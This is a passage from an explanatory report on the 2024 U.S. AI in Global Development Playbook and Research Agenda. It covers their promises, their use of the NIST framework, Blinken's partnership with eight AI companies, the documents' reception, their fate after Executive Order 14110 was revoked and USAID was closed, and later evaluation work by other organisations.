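A trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign some districts to use the model and others to rely on nurses' judgement, give both the same number of extra visits, and compare deaths and interrupted treatment. Including a third group with ordinary care would let them measure the effect of the visits alone. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* argues that monitoring data and technical performance are not enough to show that a tool improved people's health or income. J-PAL is a research network that specialises in randomised trials, so it has an interest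 in recommending them, but USAID's guidance had similarly told evaluators to compare AI with the alternatives. Without such a comparison, the TRACE-TB figures are a good reason to run a trial but only weak support for the nationwide expansion that USAID and the Wadhwani Institute were already preparing with the Indian government.

### What the United States promised

The notes on U.S. support contain only a few promises of new work:

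- USAID would set up a Responsible AI Fund in 2024 to pay for, and rigorously evaluate, ways of strengthening AI ecosystems around the world.
- USAID would work with international partners to give innovators and entrepreneurs wider access to compute.
- The United States would invest in more inclusive benchmarks and try to make ready-made AI tools useful to more communities.
- Through its Advancing Digital Democracy initiative, USAID would help dozens of countries guard against misuse, strengthen laws on AI that respect rights, and attract investment in responsible start-ups.
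- The United States would expand its training programmes and add new ones on AI policy.

The fund was the most definite of the five promises, since it had a purpose and a starting year. The Playbook does not give the fund's size, the amount of compute or the number of benchmarks. Three of the promises depended on USAID continuing to exist. The only figure the Playbook gives for U.S. foreign aid for AI is $15 million over five years, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken had announced a year earlier. Some of the existing programmes in the notes had little to do with poorer countries. For instance, the National AI Research Resource pilot, in the chapter on compute, serves researchers based in the United States.

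### How far the Playbook applies the NIST framework

USAID and the State Department had to adapt the NIST framework to conditions abroad. The executive summary describes the result as aligned with the framework and building on it.

The AI in Global Development Playbook mentions NIST's AI Risk Management Framework only a few times. The introduction lists questions based on the risks the framework identifies, such as what diverse data would mean in a community with limited internet access. Later, the Playbook refers companies to NIST's generative AI profile for safeguards against known harms, recommends the framework as an aid to transparency, and praises NIST for consulting the public while writing it. It does not organise its recommendations under the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) or work through those functions for a ministry or company in a poorer country.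 The State Department's earlier human rights profile came closer to this by attaching advice to specific actions in the framework.

There is a reasonable case for the Playbook's approach. It concentrates on shortages of data, skills and electricity, and the framework is of no use without those resources. Many of the recommendations also fit the framework's functions without naming them. For example, testing for language bias is part of measuring, and moving money away from failed projects is part of managing.

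The Playbook covers five of the order's six kinds of conditions in depth. It covers security less, mostly in passages on cyberattacks and other misuse and a paragraph on military AI. The order also required the Playbook to draw lessons from development programmes' past use of AI, but its case studies were chosen as examples of "exemplary work". The Playbook notes that many AI projects never reach a useful scale, but it doesn't examine a failed project and explain why it failed. The Guanajuato review comes closest to doing this.

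An official who wanted to apply the framework would therefore still have to do most of the adapting. The Playbook links to a checklist that the reviewers wrote for Guanajuato, which would probably help more at that point. The checklist has six phases for policymakers and technical teams, from the legal basis for a system to what the system should do, with questions about data, design and decisions.

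## Reception and fate, September 2024 to December 2026

The State Department and USAID released both documents in New York on 23 September 2024, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the release that day, according to the State Department fact sheet *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024). Digital Policy Alert dates the Research Agenda to 20 September, when the department may have approved or posted the text, but the public announcement makes 23 September the better date.

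### What Blinken announced

The documents were a small part of the event. Blinken (2024) described them in one sentence of *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* as "new resources" for America's partners, without giving their full titles. He spent far longer on the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which joined the State Department with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A representative of each company then spoke, and none mentioned either document.

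The partnership had three aims, which Blinken called compute (access to models and processing power), capacity (training) and context (local datasets). Three of the Playbook's eight chapters cover these subjects. Another covers evaluation, which was not one of the partnership's aims. Blinken argued that wider access was "not an act of generosity" but in the interest of the United States and its firms, because diseases, rising temperatures and food shortages cross borders and people elsewhere might find ways to deal with them.

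The companies offered very different things:

- Amazon pledged $10 million in credits for its cloud service. Anthropic offered government projects up to $1 million in access to its Claude models, and OpenAI offered an initial $1 million in credits to developers and organisations in low- and middle-income countries.
- Nvidia promised $10 million a year in training. Google announced $120 million for AI education worldwide and earmarked $10 million of its wider funding for the partnership.
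- Meta planned to spend more than $10 million over two years on grants, training and advertising credits, mainly for people who build on its open Llama models.
- IBM extended an existing programme of environmental projects, worth up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028.
- Microsoft counted more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, connectivity and training in poorer regions during 2024 and 2025.

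The State Department put the joint commitment at more than $100 million but did not show how it reached that figure. Microsoft's investment alone is 120 times as large, so the total must leave most of it out. The companies' pledges come to about $87 million if one excludes Microsoft and counts only the earmarked $10 million of Google's pledge and one year of Nvidia's training. IBM's extension of its existing programme makes up half of that. The government's own $33 million would bring the total to $120 million. Much of the companies' share was in credits for their own products, which probably cost them less than the face value and could bring in paying customers later.

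Blinken told the audience that the State Department and USAID "will spend" the $33 million. The fact sheet is more cautious. The department "intends" to provide $10 million for access to AI, subject to the availability of funds, and "plans" to provide the other $23 million, working with Congress. It gave these examples of what the $23 million would pay for:

- over $12 million for programmes that use AI to advance democracy, human and labour rights, and justice;
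- about $5 million for education and exchanges;
- over $3 million for using AI to identify false information and to keep online hate from leading to violence against religious minorities;
- $1.3 million to launch USAID's "Responsible AI funding";
- $1.2 million for an AI policy framework in the member states of the Organization of American States.

The $1.3 million appears to be the Responsible AI Fund, whose size the Playbook did not give. The fund was also meant to pay for rigorous evaluation, and one large randomised trial could use up much of it.

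### Notices, praise and one hostile account

The first notices summarised the documents without assessing them. ICTworks reprinted the Playbook's executive summary on 24 September, and AIhub, a website on AI research, listed the contents of both documents the next day. The Living Library, a website on innovation in government, posted an extract in which USAID promised that the United States would continue to support poorer countries "through funding, advocacy, and convening efforts".

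The partnership with the companies drew warmer comment. SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, congratulated the State Department on a new form of public-private partnership. SIIA was partly praising its own members, which include Amazon, Google and Meta. VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, published an editorial centered on Blinken's speech.

Partnership on AI gave the most substantive praise. It called the Playbook a step towards global agreement on AI policy rooted in human rights and sustainable development. It welcomed the research on data supply chains and job quality, and was also pleased to see its proposals for studying how working conditions affect datasets, designing markets that treat data workers more fairly, and involving people outside universities. It had also published draft guidance for AI companies on dealing with suppliers of data work,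 and a template for what they should monitor and report. It had a stake in the Research Agenda's success, because it had asked the agencies to involve groups like itself in carrying it out. But unlike the other commentators, it judged the text against specific proposals it had made months earlier.

The Biden administration judged the documents by whether the agencies had finished them. On the order's first anniversary, the White House reported that agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule, more than a hundred in all. The Playbook and the Research Agenda came last in its list of achievements abroad. The White House said the Playbook incorporated principles and practices from the NIST framework, though the text mentions the framework only a few times. It gave no example of a government, company or university using either document, but both had been published only five weeks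 earlier.

In March 2025, MRC Free Speech America published a hostile account of the September announcements. The group is part of the Media Research Center, a conservative organisation that monitors the press. Its *Initiative #8* (2025) listed the partnership among 57 "censorship initiatives" of the Biden administration. The group wrote that the partnership's stated purpose was to train AI to favour certain ideologies, and that the State Department had pledged over $3 million for AI to censor false information and hate.

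The first claim is wrong about the stated purpose, which was to widen access to compute, training and local data. The second has some basis. The $3 million was for identifying false information and preventing violence, and the State Department did not mention removing posts. But software that finds false statements can also help a platform or a government suppress them, and the department did not say who would decide what was false or what would happen to the posts. The article also described USAID's Responsible AI money as funding for more censorship, although the State Department had said only that the money would pay for AI-related programmes. The group criticised the partnership and its funding but did not discuss the advice in the Playbook or the Research Agenda.

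The documents had little chance to attract attention because of their timing. They came out six weeks before a presidential election, and the Republican platform had promised in July to repeal the executive order that called for them.

### The revocation and the end of USAID

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 119 days after Blinken's announcement. The same day, he ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid while officials reviewed whether each programme served American interests. The State Department then told most organisations with existing grants and contracts to stop work.

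USAID's website went offline on 1 February 2025. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio became the agency's acting head, and in March he announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over the remaining functions by 1 July, then cut more than a thousand of its own jobs in the United States that month. The cuts at USAID and the State Department ended or weakened much American work on internet freedom and digital rights.

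The revocation had little direct legal effect on the two documents. Biden's order had required officials to write them, which they had already done, and had not required later editions. Neither document gave anyone a right or a duty that Trump could take away, and a university in Nairobi, for example, could still follow the Research Agenda. The NIST framework was also unaffected at first, because NIST had published it nine months before Biden signed the order.

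A second order, which Trump signed on 23 January, was more relevant. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with his new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The instruction was broad enough to cover both documents but did not name them. It is unclear whether the reviewers decided separately on either one.

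The Playbook's authority abroad came from USAID, which wrote it, awarded grants, and had staff in dozens of countries who could explain the advice to a ministry. By July 2025 USAID had stopped operating. This removed most of the Playbook's influence, with no need to withdraw the document. A health ministry could still follow the recommendation to bring in independent evaluators, but could no longer ask USAID to help pay for them.

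The Playbook's original page also disappeared when USAID's website closed. ICTworks reprinted the executive summary, and a Chinese translation includes much more of the text. The National Archives keeps the White House's anniversary list on its copy of Biden's website, labeled as historical material "frozen in time". The State Department moves each past administration's web pages to a public archive, which is the natural place to look for the Research Agenda.

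### What became of the promises

The Playbook's notes on U.S. support included five promises of new work. For most of them, Blinken's announcement included money or a programme that could have been a first step.

| Promise | Related step in September 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Fund | $1.3 million planned for its launch | Unknown whether USAID made any awards; it could not run the fund after 1 July 2025 |
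| Wider access to compute | Partnership with eight companies; $10 million intended from the State Department | Begun, with a call for projects; awards unknown |
| More inclusive benchmarks and adaptable AI tools | Partnership's work on local datasets; no sum for benchmarks | Unknown |
| Help for dozens of countries through Advancing Digital Democracy | Over $12 million planned for related work on democracy and rights | Unknown; USAID could not continue it after 1 July 2025 |
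| More training, including on AI policy | About $5 million planned for education and exchanges | Unknown |

The promise on compute got furthest. Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK) told universities in a notice, *Project proposal for the “Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)” initiative*, that the State Department had called for projects and expected to provide $10 million. A flyer that YÖK circulated set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for expressions of interest. The $10 million was foreign assistance, and the government paused new commitments of foreign aid 11 days before the deadline.

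The companies' pledges did not depend on federal grants, so Amazon could still give away cloud credits and Nvidia could still train developers during the pause. But without the State Department to choose projects or compare results, each company would decide for itself whom to help. A company may reasonably prefer start-ups likely to become customers, while a development agency might have given priority to a rural clinic that would never become one.

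The cancelled work would also be hard to trace by the Playbook's headings. USAID usually paid for AI inside larger health, farming or education projects. If it cancelled a tuberculosis contract, any software in it was cancelled too, without anyone announcing the end of an AI programme.

### American policy after July 2025

The Trump administration set out its own approach on 23 July 2025, when it published America's AI Action Plan and Trump signed three executive orders, as MRC Free Speech America noted in an update to its article. One barred federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Another sped up permits for data centres. The third, on exporting the American AI technology stack, replaced much of the earlier policy towards other countries.

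"Stack" means all the layers an AI system needs. The third order told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose packages. Each package had to include computer hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing and labelling data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health, education or farming. The companies had to name their target countries, explain who would build and run the data centres, and comply with export controls. The government could support the sale with loans, guarantees, insurance or technical assistance.

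The administration's main reason was competition with China. It argued that if American companies did not meet foreign demand, other countries would come to depend on a rival's technology and standards. Part of this argument had support before Trump took office. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in September 2024 that American policymakers had rarely prioritised economic ties with Africa and that other powers had filled the gap. But it also credited American aid programmes with saving millions of lives, and it wanted AI to make them cheaper and more precise. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also discussed AI in poorer countries in the context of geostrategic competition.

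The two administrations' policies were more alike than their language suggests. Blinken had also called wider access to American AI a national interest, and his partnership gave away credits for American products. They differed mainly on who pays and what the buyer needs to know before buying. A health ministry that bought a complete package might have a working system sooner than one that had to assemble computing, data and staff. But the export order did not require the companies to show that their product improved patients' health, or to test it in the local language. The Playbook had advised ministries and companies to do both. Buying a package from one group of suppliers could also make it expensive to switch later, a risk for governments that already worry about depending on foreign technology.

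Poorer countries may have trouble affording the packages. Loans and guarantees make a purchase easier to finance, but the buyer still has to repay the loan. That could suit a government that wants a national data centre, but it does much less for a community that wants to record its own language, because the project may not earn any revenue to repay the loan. Some digital rights advocates also objected to the wider retreat from aid and diplomacy, arguing that the United States was giving up its defence of an open internet along with its influence.

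The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The Playbook had a chapter on climate and urged donors to support fact-checkers, and inclusion and equity was the first of the Research Agenda's three principles. So although Trump's orders did not name either document, a U.S. official who promoted one after July 2025 would have been contradicting U.S. policy at the time.

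### Who does comparable work now

Research organisations and other donors have continued work on several of the Playbook's subjects, most visibly evaluation. The Center for Global Development, a development policy research institute, published its *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* in April 2026. The centre brought together 30 experts in computer science, economics, gender studies and development to agree on a standard set of evaluation practices. It had found that technical teams tend to measure how well a product performs and overlook its effect on people, while economists measure the effect and may neglect the technology.

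The Playbook had already advised evaluators of diagnostic tools to measure what happens to patients. Evaluators need the technical measurements too. For example, an economist can compare the test scores of pupils who had an AI mathematics tutor with those of pupils who did not. If the pupils with the tutor score no higher, the comparison alone cannot show whether the tutor made mistakes, the pupils ignored it or the school had too few working tablets.

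J-PAL puts more weight on randomised trials. Its *AI Evidence Playbook* describes six ways AI could speed up development and explains how trials can show who benefits, who is left out and what side effects a programme has. It is meant to prevent wasted money as well as harm. Both organisations cover evaluation in more depth than USAID did in one chapter, and their guides could help an official carry out that chapter's advice. The overlap is weak evidence that USAID influenced them, since development economists were running randomised trials long before 2024.

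The closest equivalent on government policy is the German-backed AI Policy Playbook. According to BMZ Digital.Global's *Local answers to global AI challenges*, it contains interviews with policymakers, an analysis of existing policies, case studies and recommendations with practical tips. USAID also consulted officials, but it organised its advice by subject and type of reader. The German-backed guide starts with how policymakers handled particular problems, which officials drafting an AI strategy may find easier to use.

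Other donors have moved to address the shortage of local data. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Devex, a news organisation that covers foreign aid, reported that a group of donors had committed $10 million to include African languages in AI models. They planned open datasets, models and applications. Laurent Elder, who manages one of the programmes involved, cited a study that found over 2,500 times more data online in English than in all local African languages combined. The donors announced the commitment within weeks of the American freeze. It matched the sum the State Department had intended for its partnership with the companies.
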